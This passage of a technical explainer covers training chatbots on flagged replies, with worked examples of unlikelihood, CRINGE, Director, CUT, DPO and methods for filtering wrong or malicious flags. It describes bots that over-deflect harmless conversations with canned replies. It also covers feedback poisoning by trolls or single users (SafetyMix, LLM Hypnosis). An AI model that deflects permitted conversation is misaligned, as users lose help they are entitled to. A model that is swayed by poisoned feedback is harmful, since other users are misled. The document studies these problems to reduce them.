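On the FITS conversations, training on flags seems to have had the opposite effect. When a user asked for the best studio monitors, BlenderBot 2 asked what type of music they liked. After training, the unlikelihood, Director and CRINGE models each recommended a product. Workers in FITS could flag a reply for being unhelpful, whereas the labels in the safety test concerned only toxicity. What a model learns to avoid depends on what people objected to, and a change of subject is a fault only if somebody flags it. (These are a handful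 of published samples, so they can't show how often any of the models changed the subject.)

### Why the scores barely detect it

A safety classifier doesn't measure relevance, so a bot that answered every toxic message by asking about pets would score 100%. CRINGE's second round would make that question even more likely, because the classifier would label it good and likelihood training would then reinforce it.

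F1 on ConvAI2 was meant to detect a bot that also avoids acceptable replies, but people in that dataset chat about their jobs, families and hobbies. A model could deflect every message about illness or religion and its F1 on those conversations would barely drop.

Generic replies can also get a high F1 in ordinary chat. Suppose someone says they have just come home from work, and the human reply in the dataset is "Do you like it? I have two jobs". A bot that answers "Do you have any pets? I have cats" shares the words "do", "you", "I" and "have" with that reply. Each reply has eight words, so the bot's F1 is 50%, while the models in the safety test averaged about 16%.

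A better test, which neither team ran, would be to ask the bot harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as how to comfort a friend who has just received a racist message, and have people judge whether it answered.

### One canned reply

The safety experiment for BlenderBot 3x comes closer, because Xu and colleagues measured quality and safety on conversations from the bot's public deployment, using a reward model trained to reject irrelevant replies as well as unsafe ones.

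The starting point was the 3-billion-parameter model that had already trained on good and bad replies. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra examples. "Harmless" in the table means conversations with no safety violations, and "hostile" means those in which at least 5% of the messages were violations. All the figures are percentages:

| Extra training examples | Judged good | F1 | Safe, harmless | Safe, hostile |
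|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 17.48 | 97.8 | 59.8 |
| Unsafe replies as negatives | 71.3 | 12.27 | 98.0 | 64.8 |
| One canned reply | 39.7 | 13.82 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Varied canned replies | 87.7 | 15.59 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Varied canned replies, also as negatives in safe contexts | 90.4 | 17.18 | 100 | 99.6 |
| The same, plus unsafe replies as negatives | 88.8 | 17.35 | 100 | 99.8 |

At least part of the damage from penalising the unsafe replies, described earlier, was a loss of fluency rather than over-suppression, as the model's often incoherent messages show.

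Training on a single canned reply is a much clearer case of suppressing acceptable replies. The researchers replaced each of the bot's unsafe replies with one such as "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" and trained the model on these replacements with ordinary likelihood training. The model became almost perfectly safe, but the share of its replies judged good fell by more than half because it also gave the canned reply in harmless conversations.

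The paper doesn't report how often the bot gave the canned reply. If the reward model rejected every canned reply and accepted 90.4% of the others, the bot would have given the canned reply roughly 56% of the time. The real figure could be higher, since the reward model may have accepted the canned reply where it was appropriate.

Training used no penalty on the unsafe replies, so positive examples alone can cause over-suppression. The researchers suggest that the reply appeared too often in the training data and was too loosely connected to its contexts. If thousands of different conversations all continue with the same sentence, the model can lower its loss by making that sentence more probable everywhere, without learning what the conversations have in common.

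F1 also ranks the two failures in the wrong order. It is higher for the model with one canned reply than for the model trained on unsafe replies as negatives (13.82 against 12.27), even though the reward model accepted far fewer of the canned-reply model's responses. Still, F1 fell by 3.7 points here, and it is more useful when developers measure it on conversations where the bot might deflect.

To connect the safe reply to its context, a program picked out a name or other specific term from the last message and inserted it into one of several templates. The bot would then say that this topic seemed sensitive. This brought the share of good replies back to 87.7%, but the bot still deflected too often.

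### How negative examples can undo the damage

The bot still gave canned replies in harmless conversations, a problem that negative examples are meant to correct. Using these replies as CRINGE negatives in harmless contexts made the same kind of reply a positive example after an unsafe message and a negative one after a harmless message. The model then had to use the context, because it could no longer do well by making such replies more or less likely everywhere.

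Suppose that after "My dog died yesterday" the overcautious bot gives a probability of 0.30 each to "Talking", the first word of a canned deflection, and "I", which might begin "I'm so sorry". If the program draws "I" as the alternative, one CRINGE step of size 1 lowers the probability of "Talking" to 0.17 and raises that of "I" to 0.46. The ordinary reply becomes more likely because the penalty falls on the deflection itself.

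One likely reason the CRINGE loss worked so well here and so badly on the unsafe replies is the quality of the alternatives. In a harmless conversation, the model can already produce many good replies, so its top predictions will usually include one. After an abusive message, many of its alternatives may be abusive or evasive. The assignment problem is also milder for a canned reply, because the whole reply is out of place and most of the damage comes from starting it.

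The last row of the table supports this explanation. After the model had learned both when to deflect and when not to, the researchers added the unsafe replies as negatives again, and the share of good replies fell by 1.6 points instead of 19.1. Xu and colleagues describe the last version as a slight improvement. Safety and F1 did improve slightly, but the reward model's score did not. The differences are small enough that either version would be a reasonable choice.

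One weakness of the safety figures is that the same classifier picked out the unsafe examples and scored the finished models. The negative examples came from safe contexts, so they taught the bot not to deflect when nothing sensitive had come up. They may have done little to stop it from deflecting a serious question in a conversation that looks unsafe, and the experiment didn't score that case separately.

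### Letting a written criticism choose the words

Supplying good examples repairs the damage after the penalty has fallen on harmless words, but a developer can also try to avoid penalising those words. *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), which uses written criticisms to decide which tokens to penalise.

For each flawed response, the model computes the probability of every token twice. The first time, the prompt includes the real criticism and asks for a response that matches it. The second time, the prompt contains made-up praise instead. Training penalises a token if

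p(token, with the criticism) > λ · p(token, with the praise)

where λ is 1.1 or 1.2. A token therefore has to be at least 10% or 20% more probable under the criticism than under the praise.

Suppose the reply "Your dog was stupid" is criticized for insulting the dog. "Stupid" might have a probability of 0.40 with the criticism and 0.02 with the praise, so it easily meets the threshold and is penalized. "Dog" might have a probability of 0.80 both times. With λ at 1.1, it would need a probability above 0.88 (1.1 × 0.80) with the criticism, so it isn't penalized. CUT also applies the likelihood loss to the words it doesn't penalize, so the harmless part of a bad reply is treated as a positive example and becomes more probable.

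The penalty is the unlikelihood loss multiplied by a weight that grows with the token's probability when the criticism is in the prompt. If that weight were 0.40 for "stupid", and the word's probability without the criticism were 0.05, the push on its logit would be only 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. Selecting tokens this way protects "dog", but it doesn't strengthen the push on an improbable insult. A second part of the loss trains the model to reproduce flawed responses when their criticism is in the prompt and good responses when it isn't, so that it learns to distinguish the two cases.

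The researchers used 1,317 existing criticisms to train two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The chat version won 81.1% of the comparisons before training and 90.7% after it. The base version rose from 1.9% to 61.1%, while the best of four other methods using the same criticisms reached 10.2%. The base version had not been trained to follow instructions beforehand, so the chat version's gain is probably a better estimate of how much CUT improves a working chatbot. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the chat version improved from 45.4% to 52.6%.

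In an experiment relevant to over-suppression, researchers penalised every token of the flawed responses instead of only those CUT selects. Training failed to converge, and the model scored 0 on both TruthfulQA and a summarisation test, compared with 52.6 and 40.1 with CUT.

The instruction data contained no good responses, which may partly explain the failure. Without selection, nothing in training raised the probability of the harmless words in reply to an ordinary prompt. But training also failed on the summarisation data, which did include good summaries. Such training doesn't always fail, since earlier dialogue models still worked after a penalty on every token, but the result suggests that the harmless words can matter a great deal.

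CUT depends on criticisms that say what is wrong with a response, so a bare thumbs down would be no use. Xu and colleagues first tried it on a dataset whose comments mostly praised the responses, and it did poorly until they had GPT-4 write new comments that pointed out mistakes. They tested CUT on following instructions and on summarisation, but not on open-ended conversation.

### Choosing words without a criticism

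Two methods from the autumn of 2026 need no written criticism. Their developers tested both on reasoning, not on dialogue.

*Negative Self-Distillation*, from September, has the model produce its own bad influence. The model first solves a mathematics problem. It then reads its solution and writes an instruction that would encourage flawed reasoning on that particular problem. The gate described earlier then gives each token of the solution a weight of

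G = max(0, p(with the bad instruction) − p(without it))

A token whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.40 gets a weight of 0.35. The gate uses the difference between the two probabilities, whereas CUT uses their ratio, so a token that becomes ten times as probable but only reaches 0.01 gets almost no penalty.

The method raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 percentage points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for one with 4 billion and 6.0 points for one with 8 billion. It also increased the 4-billion-parameter model's use of expressions such as "Wait", with which a model begins to check its own work, from 3.6 to 7.5 per answer. Training the same model instead to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the correct solution reduced the count to 2.2, and rewarding it for confidence reduced it to 0.8. As with the canned reply, training can suppress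 useful expressions without penalising them directly.

It is less clear that the gate finds careless reasoning. The method still performed competitively when irrelevant Wikipedia articles replaced the bad instruction. Perhaps distraction and carelessness make similar words more probable. Or perhaps the exact choice of penalised words matters less, as long as training penalises only a minority of words.

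*Pivot-SD*, from October, goes by a token's influence on the rest of the answer. It applies to masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in the words they are most confident about first. Filling one blank can make the others much easier to predict. The method measures this with entropy, a number that is high when a model is undecided among many words and zero when it is certain. The score of each step is

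g = (total entropy before − total entropy after) / number of blanks left

where both totals cover only the blanks that are still empty after the step. If two remaining blanks have entropies of 1.0 and 0.6 before a step and 0.4 and 0.2 after it, the score is (1.6 − 0.6)/2 = 0.5.

The method trains only on the ten highest-scoring tokens, called pivots, from each attempt of up to 256 tokens. Likelihood training raises the pivots' probability if the final answer is correct, and the unlikelihood loss lowers it if the answer is wrong.

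The researchers trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, on four attempts at each of 200 questions. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved on two mathematics tests and two programming tests, including versions that chose the tokens differently:

| Tokens used in training | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.4 | 75.1 | 32.3 | 43.1 |
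| Pivots | 37.5 | 79.5 | 40.4 | 47.1 |
| All blanks at the pivot steps | 35.0 | 74.4 | 36.8 | 44.5 |
| Tokens from random steps | 29.9 | 76.5 | 39.0 | 44.8 |
| Random tokens at the pivot steps | 34.9 | 76.5 | 34.8 | 45.2 |

On every test, using only the pivots scored 2.5 to 5.1 points higher than using all the blanks. When the researchers trained only on correct attempts, neither choice was consistently better. Selecting the pivots therefore seems to matter mainly for the penalty, as one would expect if penalising everything also suppresses correct steps.

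Even with selection, the researchers worried that the penalty would suppress too much. They used a penalty weight of 1 for MATH and 5 for GSM8K, but reduced it to 0.02 for programming, where the training and test problems came from different collections.

However, a pivot in a wrong answer isn't necessarily a mistake. A correct first step may determine much of what follows, and the method would penalise that step if the model made an arithmetic error later. In conversation, penalising influential words might be useful. For example, the fault in BlenderBot 3's reply about science fiction lay in the words that committed it to that subject. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on flagged replies.

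The closest evidence from dialogue comes from Shi and colleagues' variant of Director, described earlier, which did not penalize words that also occurred in the corrected reply. It raised the share of good replies by 2.3 percentage points, but it needed a correction for each bad reply.

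## What happens when the flags are wrong?

A wrong flag makes a model less likely to give a good reply. If the penalty weight is large, even a minority of wrong flags can make the model assign a higher probability to the worse word than to the better one.

Wrong flags may also be common. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check replies that BlenderBot 3's users had liked, flagged or left without a reaction. Three workers judged each reply, and the majority decided:

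| User's reaction | Replies in the deployment | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Flagged as off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Flagged as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Flagged as nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Flagged for another reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

If these shares hold for all the flagged replies, crowdworkers would call about 49% of them good. They called 82.5% of the replies without a reaction good, so the flags are still informative. But a developer who trusted every flag would train the bot away from about one good reply for every bad one.

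### Disagreement, carelessness and sabotage

A user's flag can be valid even when a crowdworker disagrees with it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan. The complaint is fair, but most people who ask for pasta wouldn't share it. The researchers used a language model to classify whether written complaints from real chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it put only 47.9% in that group. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications. Complaints that don't apply to everyone could help a chatbot adapt to one person but would be misleading evidence of what other people want.

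An outside judge may also miss a fault that the user noticed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues put errors into good answers, such as a wrong name or a reversed condition, and had two models repair the answers with and without feedback. When only the repair written with feedback fixed the error, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that repair 80.9% of the time if the smaller model had written both versions, but only 54.6% of the time if the larger model had. Crowdworkers may be better or worse than this judge at spotting such faults, but some of the disputed flags in BlenderBot 3 were probably right.

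Careless clicks are hard to count because they look the same in the data as sincere complaints. Some habits that look careless are systematic. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's social chatbots often gave no thumbs up when the bot asked a clarifying question, but did react to the final answer. Models trained to predict thumbs up therefore favoured wordy replies over clarifying questions. Collecting more reactions wouldn't fix this, since the new ones would have the same bias.

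Deliberate sabotage is a real danger. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user's votes can change a model's behaviour for everyone. But sabotage doesn't seem to explain most of the disputed flags in BlenderBot 3. About a quarter of the conversations were hostile, meaning that a safety classifier objected to more than 5% of the messages. If trolls were behind most of the disputed flags, crowdworkers should have rejected a much larger share of the flags in hostile conversations than in the others. They judged 48.2% of the replies flagged as nonsensical in hostile conversations to be good, compared with 54.4% in the others. For "off topic" the figures were 35.6% and 38.8%, and only for "inappropriate" was the hostile figure higher (50.0% against 44.0%). This evidence isn't conclusive, because the bot wrote more bad replies in hostile conversations, so even a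 random flag was more likely to be right there.

Likes from hostile conversations look more suspicious, since crowdworkers rejected 19.1% of them, compared with 8.3% elsewhere. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) suggests one reason. In two large collections of chats, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request. A developer who worries only about malicious thumbs down could miss these likes.

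### What wrong flags do to a good word

Suppose only two tokens can follow "That is": "sad", which is good and has probability p, and "funny", which is bad and has probability 1 − p. People have labelled many replies that continue with "sad", and they wrongly flagged a share q of them. As with the comma that occurred in both good and flagged replies, the likelihood loss on the accepted replies and the unlikelihood loss on the flagged ones pull p in opposite directions. They balance where (1 − q)/p = αq/(1 − p), which gives

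p = (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + αq)

Without wrong flags, p would approach 1. With them, "sad" settles at these probabilities:

| Share wrongly flagged (q) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

At α = 1, the model reproduces the error rate. At α = 5 and q = 0.2, it gives "funny" a higher probability than "sad", even though people accepted four out of five replies with "sad". This happens whenever α exceeds (1 − q)/q, which is 4 here. As α increases, a chatbot that always writes its most probable token would show no harm up to that point and then switch to the wrong word, while one that samples its words would get worse gradually.

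The last row uses a rough estimate for BlenderBot 3. If the crowdworkers' judgements hold for all the likes and flags, users liked about 46,000 good replies and flagged about 27,000, so q is 27/73, or 0.37. The switch would then come at an α of only 1.7.

Some likes are wrong too, and lowering α makes them more harmful. By the same estimate, users liked about 16% of the bad replies they reacted to. A bad word with that share of likes would settle at 0.27 with α at 0.5, at 0.16 with α at 1 and at 0.04 with α at 5. A large α therefore protects against undeserved likes but makes undeserved flags more harmful. Since undeserved flags seem to have been the bigger problem in BlenderBot 3, a fairly small α suits raw flags like these.

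The table also applies to CRINGE, since CRINGE and unlikelihood are identical when there are only two tokens. With more tokens, CRINGE does slightly worse because it pushes the flagged token's probability down harder. For q = 0.2 and α = 1, "sad" would settle at about 0.76 instead of 0.80 if five equally probable words shared the rest of the probability.

Director learns from the wrong flags in its second output layer, where the score of "sad" settles at 1 − q, the share of accepted replies (0.80 when q is 0.2). The weight of the classifier loss doesn't change this value, because it multiplies the losses on accepted and flagged replies equally. The wrong flags can change the language-model layer's probability for "sad" only through the shared transformer.

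The damage appears during generation, when Arora and colleagues raise the score to the power γ. At γ = 1, "sad", which scores 0.8, loses a fifth of its probability relative to an equally good word that nobody has wrongly flagged and that scores close to 1. At γ = 5, the setting they used for safety, it loses two thirds, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. With q at 0.37, it would lose 90% at that setting.

A high γ also magnifies correct differences between the classifier's scores. If "sad" scores 0.63 and "funny" 0.16, the classifier multiplies the odds of "sad" over "funny" by about 4 at γ = 1 and about 1,000 at γ = 5. Wrong flags therefore mostly distort Director's choice among acceptable words, unless people flag a good word more often than a bad one. A developer who finds the flags unreliable can also lower γ without retraining.

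These calculations cover a very simple case. No published experiment appears to have compared how well unlikelihood, CRINGE and Director work at controlled rates of wrong flags.

### Judging messages or judging users

A developer can try to remove wrong labels before training. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark called SafetyMix to test ways of doing this. They started with messages with reliable safety labels, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and corrupted some users' labels in known ways. They then trained a classifier on 200 of these messages and tested how well it sorted 1,000 correctly labelled ones into safe and unsafe.

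Half of the simulated users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. Standard trolls reversed 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. Lazy trolls often labelled at random, and "safe trolls" called everything safe. "Gaslight trolls" wrote only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe.

To filter single messages, the researchers split the data into parts and trained a classifier on all but one. They used it to predict the labels in the remaining part and removed every message where the prediction differed from the user's label. To filter users, they counted how often each user's labels differed from the predictions and discarded all messages from users above a threshold. A combined filter discarded the worst users' messages and then removed suspicious messages from the rest.

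It can help to judge users rather than single messages. Suppose the classifier classifies 80% of messages correctly. It will then disagree with about 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of a standard troll's. Filtering single messages would discard a fifth of the helper's correct labels. Discarding every user with at least five disagreements in ten would lose only about 3% of the helpers and catch about 94% of the trolls.

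The actual classifiers had to learn from the corrupted labels themselves, so the filters worked less well than this. The table gives the final error rates, averaged over safe and unsafe messages:

| Filter | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Lazy trolls | Safe trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Single messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
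| Combined | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that methods that consider users work best. This holds for the combined filter, but against standard and lazy trolls, filtering out whole users worked worse than filtering out single messages. One reason is that a standard troll labels a fifth of the messages correctly, and removing the user also discards those labels.

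Filtering hurts slightly when there are no trolls, because it removes some correct labels. The researchers' "soft" filter avoided this by averaging the trust in a message with the trust in its author's other messages. It kept the error rate at 4% with helpers only and reduced the error rate with standard trolls to 15%.

Against gaslight trolls, none of the filters did better than ordinary training. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of the subtle unsafe messages these trolls wrote, so the classifier had little evidence that the labels were wrong. The same could happen with a chatbot if the only people who raise a subject want to mislead it.

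SafetyMix differs from flags on a chatbot's replies in important ways. Its users labelled their own messages, and the researchers measured a classifier's errors, not a chatbot's replies. Half the users were trolls, and the training set was deliberately tiny. The researchers also tried the soft filter on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, where it picked out poor messages better than judging each message alone did. But the users hadn't labelled those messages, so the test didn't show whether the filter could find false flags.

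### Filtering the flags from BlenderBot 3

For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues filtered whole users. They removed all the reactions from anyone who disagreed too often with a classifier's predictions, then trained reward models on the result. The test used only replies on which three crowdworkers had agreed:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' raw reactions | 80.7% |
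| Users' reactions after filtering | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered reactions | 89.2% |

Filtering added only 1.3 points. Such a small gain is plausible if most of the disputed flags came from honest disagreement, which a filter for trolls can't resolve. The filter also can't reliably classify someone who reacted only once or twice. The SafetyMix results suggest that the combined filter might have done better.

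Crowdworkers' labels were far more useful per item than raw reactions. A reward model trained on 1,931 labels reached 82.5% accuracy on validation data, higher than one trained on about 79,000 reactions. Adding the reactions to those labels raised accuracy to 83.8%, but with 7,724 labels the reactions no longer helped (87.1% without them, 87.0% with them). Free reactions therefore seem most useful to a developer who can't afford many crowdworker labels.

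The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, because their judgements also served as the correct answers. If a user had a good personal reason to flag a reply that three crowdworkers liked, a reward model that matched the user's judgement would be marked wrong.

Han and colleagues applied no major filtering to the heart reactions they collected from Meta AI users, and they kept adversarial examples, partly to avoid introducing their own biases.

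### Why a reward model helps

The chatbot itself gained more from a reward model than one might expect from these accuracies. In the earlier comparison of BlenderBot 3x versions, F1 was 15.22 with users' raw reactions and 16.78 with labels from a reward model trained on those reactions.

One explanation is that a reward model averages over similar replies. Suppose users wrongly flag 20% of the replies that offer sympathy for a dead pet. The reward model learns to give such replies an 80% chance of being good. If it labels every reply above 50% as good, it corrects the wrong flags, and q falls from 0.2 to 0. But if users flag most replies of some acceptable kind, the reward model will label all of them bad, and q will rise to 1.

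The amount of data changed too. Users had reacted to only about 4% of the bot's replies, while the reward model could label all of them, so the rise in F1 could come from cleaner labels, more labels or both. Training on the same 4% of replies with the reward model's labels would have separated the two effects, but Xu and colleagues didn't report such a test.

An experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests that reward models can tolerate considerable honest disagreement between annotators. Three annotators compared the same pairs of replies. One reward model learned only from the pairs on which all three agreed, and another learned from every pair, using one annotator's choice at random. On a test set of unanimous pairs, the first model scored 70.9% and the second 71.0%, up from 66.8% before this training. The second model had more pairs to learn from, which may have made up for the noise.

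Disagreement between annotators did more harm in the test data than in the training data. When the test used one annotator's choice per pair, the same two models scored 59.0% and 60.2%, compared with 59.0% before training. A developer who tests on raw flags could wrongly conclude that training had not helped.

### Correcting the loss with a few checked labels

Some replies get more wrong flags than others. People will mostly agree that a bot made a mistake if it booked a meeting for the wrong time, but they may disagree about whether a worried user needs practical advice or comfort. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates two error rates for each reply: μ, the chance that a user flags it although it is good, and ν, the chance that a user accepts it although it is bad.

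Flags alone aren't enough to estimate these rates, so the method also needs a small set of checked labels. A network predicts μ and ν for each reply, and the program uses them to correct the user's label. It then matches these replies with checked ones on similar subjects and adjusts the network to bring their labels closer together.

The reward model trains on a loss that allows for the errors. If ℓ(good) and ℓ(bad) are the ordinary losses for the two labels, the corrected losses are

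- for an accepted reply: [(1 − ν) ℓ(good) − μ ℓ(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)
- for a flagged reply: [(1 − μ) ℓ(bad) − ν ℓ(good)] / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.2 and ν is 0. An accepted reply then has a loss of 1.25 ℓ(good) − 0.25 ℓ(bad), and a flagged one has a loss of ℓ(bad). Users accept a good reply four times out of five, so its average loss is

0.8 × [1.25 ℓ(good) − 0.25 ℓ(bad)] + 0.2 × ℓ(bad) = ℓ(good)

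The wrong flags cancel out on average, provided the estimated rates are right.

Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets by corrupting the labels of 95% of the training examples and keeping the other 5% clean. On a safety dataset, the reward model explained 65% of the variation in the true labels without the correction and 80% with it. Using one error rate for all replies gave only 69%, so most of the gain came from estimating the rates separately. They then used the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning. Its safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 with the corrected one.

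Pan and colleagues simulated errors whose rates varied from reply to reply, the situation their method was designed for. Real users' mistakes may be harder to predict, and someone whose judgement the developer trusts has to supply the checked labels. The corrected reward model could label replies for unlikelihood, CRINGE or Director, but the researchers didn't try this.

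## Is a flagged reply more useful when it is paired with a better one?

A flagged reply is usually more useful alongside a better one, because the better reply gives the model something to imitate. It is less clear whether both replies must answer the same message. The pairwise version of the CRINGE loss clearly beat the original when both trained on the same ranked answers, but a later method trained on split-up pairs did at least as well as a leading pairwise method.

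### Flags and preferences

A flag records what someone thought of one reply. A preference records which of two replies to the same prompt someone liked better. If a user flags "That is funny" as an answer to "My dog died yesterday", the developer knows that the reply was bad but not what to write instead. If someone prefers "That is sad" to it, the developer has a better reply, though not necessarily a good one. ("What breed was it?" would probably win the same comparison.)

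Preferences take more work to collect than single labels. The model has to write two replies and someone has to read both, whereas a user who presses thumbs down was reading the reply anyway. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes preferences as scarce and expensive, and single labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect.

A developer can split a preference between two replies into one good label and one bad label, but if both replies were good, the worse one is wrongly flagged. To turn a flag into a preference, the developer needs a second reply. The chatbot could write several more and a reward model could pick the best, but the preference would then depend on the reward model's scores.

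### The pairwise CRINGE loss

In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu and colleagues adapted the CRINGE loss to preferences. They started from the original, binary version, applied to one preferred and one rejected reply:

L(binary) = −log p(preferred) + α · L(CRINGE on rejected)

Here p(preferred) is the probability of the whole reply, the product of its tokens' probabilities. The pairwise version multiplies this loss by a gate g, which depends on the margin M between the two replies:

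M = log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)

g = 1/(1 + exp((M − b)/τ))

L(pairwise) = g · L(binary)

The gate is close to 1 when the rejected reply is much more probable than the preferred one, and close to 0 when the reverse is true. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The gate equals 0.5 when the margin is b, and τ determines how gradually it falls towards 0.

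"That is sad" and "That is funny" differ only in their last word, so their margin M depends only on the probabilities of "sad" and "funny". If these are 0.30 and 0.40, M is log(0.30/0.40), or −0.29, and the gate is 0.57 when b is 0 and τ is 1. After training raises "sad" to 0.60 and lowers "funny" to 0.06, M is 2.30 and the gate is 0.09, so this pair counts about a sixth as much as before.

Closing the gate also lowers the loss, so training widens the margin directly as well as through the penalty. This matters because the researchers used a penalty weight α of only 0.005 to 0.01 for instruction following. With their first-round settings (α = 0.01, b = −10, τ = 10), if we count only the last word and the program draws "sad" as the alternative, a step of size 1 lowers the logit of "funny" by 0.136. In this example, most of the drop (0.110) comes from likelihood training on "sad" in the preferred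 reply, while 0.024 comes from the gate and less than 0.002 from the CRINGE penalty.

(The published formula adds up the log probabilities of a reply's tokens, but the published code averages them. Averaging keeps a long reply from looking improbable merely because it is long.)

### Repetition and instructions

On the repetition task described earlier, the binary and pairwise versions of CRINGE learned from the same 49,285 pairs of continuations. After one round, the pairwise version left slightly more repeated 3-grams than the binary one (1.39 against 1.18), but it raised F1 from 11.65 to 12.36, whereas the binary version had lowered it. After two rounds, pairwise CRINGE and direct preference optimisation (DPO) came close to the human rate of repetition, and binary CRINGE was slightly further from it. Pairwise CRINGE had a slightly higher F1 than DPO.

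The larger test was the instruction-following one described earlier, which uses a benchmark called AlpacaFarm. All the methods in the table started from the same model, which had won 36.7% of its comparisons with an older OpenAI model, and from the same 10,000 human preferences:

| Method | Win rate, one round | Win rate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise CRINGE, abrupt gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
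| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE, gradual gate | 52.0% | 54.7% |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reached 48.5%. In this reinforcement-learning method, the model writes answers and training favours those that a reward model scores highly.

The paper's main comparison is between two rounds of pairwise CRINGE, which scored 54.7%, and one round of DPO, which scored 50.2%. With equal rounds, pairwise CRINGE leads by 1.8 points after one round and 1.1 after two. The test had only 805 instructions, so differences this small could well be chance, even though each figure averages three runs. The comparison with PPO is fairer with two rounds, because PPO also used a reward model and additional instructions.

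For the second round, a reward model picked the best and worst of the model's four answers to each new instruction as a new pair. DPO gained 3.4 points from this round, pairwise CRINGE 2.7 and binary CRINGE 1.8. Repeating the training therefore helps with other losses too.

The 6.1-point gap between binary and pairwise CRINGE after one round is more convincing. But both versions learned from the same good and bad answers, so the gap measures the value of taking the margin between the two answers into account, not the value of having a better answer. About two thirds of the gap disappeared when the researchers replaced the gradual gate with one that was either fully open or fully closed. They suspect this happened because an abrupt gate provides no gradient of its own.

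### What happens to the rejected reply

DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also works on the margin between two replies, but measures how much it has changed since training began. If p₀ is a reply's probability under the original model, then

R = log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))

L = log(1 + exp(−βR))

The number β is often 0.1. The derivative of this loss contains a weight w = 1/(1 + exp(βR)), which starts at one half and shrinks as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other one.

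Words that both replies share at the beginning, such as "That is", cancel out of R, so DPO doesn't raise or lower their logits. This solves part of the assignment problem. Where the replies diverge, DPO lowers the logit of "funny" and raises that of "sad" by the same amount, βw, and leaves all other logits unchanged. CRINGE does the same to the flagged token and its sampled alternative, but in DPO a person has vouched for the alternative.

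After that point, the two replies have different contexts and their words no longer cancel. The table shows how hard each loss then pushes down a token of the rejected reply that has probability p:

| Loss | Downward push on the token's logit |
|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | p |
| Pairwise CRINGE | gα · p/(p + p⁺) + h(1 − p) |
| DPO | βw(1 − p) |

Here p⁺ is the probability of the alternative that CRINGE samples, and h is the gate's own contribution, L(binary) · g(1 − g)/τ.

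Unlikelihood pushes hardest on the tokens with the highest probability, while DPO hardly affects them. For a comma with a probability of 0.99, the unlikelihood push is 0.99 and the DPO push is 0.01 times βw. DPO's disadvantage is that, as a token becomes rare, its push weakens only through the weight w, which falls slowly. With β at 0.1 and the preferred reply's probability unchanged, w is still 0.39 after the rejected reply has become a hundred times less probable. In a reply of 20 tokens, that takes a drop of only about a fifth per token. Without w, the rejected reply would get the plain reversed loss, and Rafailov and colleagues found that removing w could make the model degenerate.

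DPO can also lower the probability of both replies, since its loss depends only on the gap between them. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that training a Llama 3 model with DPO to prefer refusals cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in dialogue, but only on single exchanges. They used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preferred and a rejected reply. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the preferred ones in the dataset, according to GPT-4. They also use unlikelihood as a baseline for other tasks, but describe it only as raising the preferred reply's probability and lowering the rejected one's, so their results for it may not apply to the −log(1 − p) loss.

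### KTO: good and bad replies without pairs

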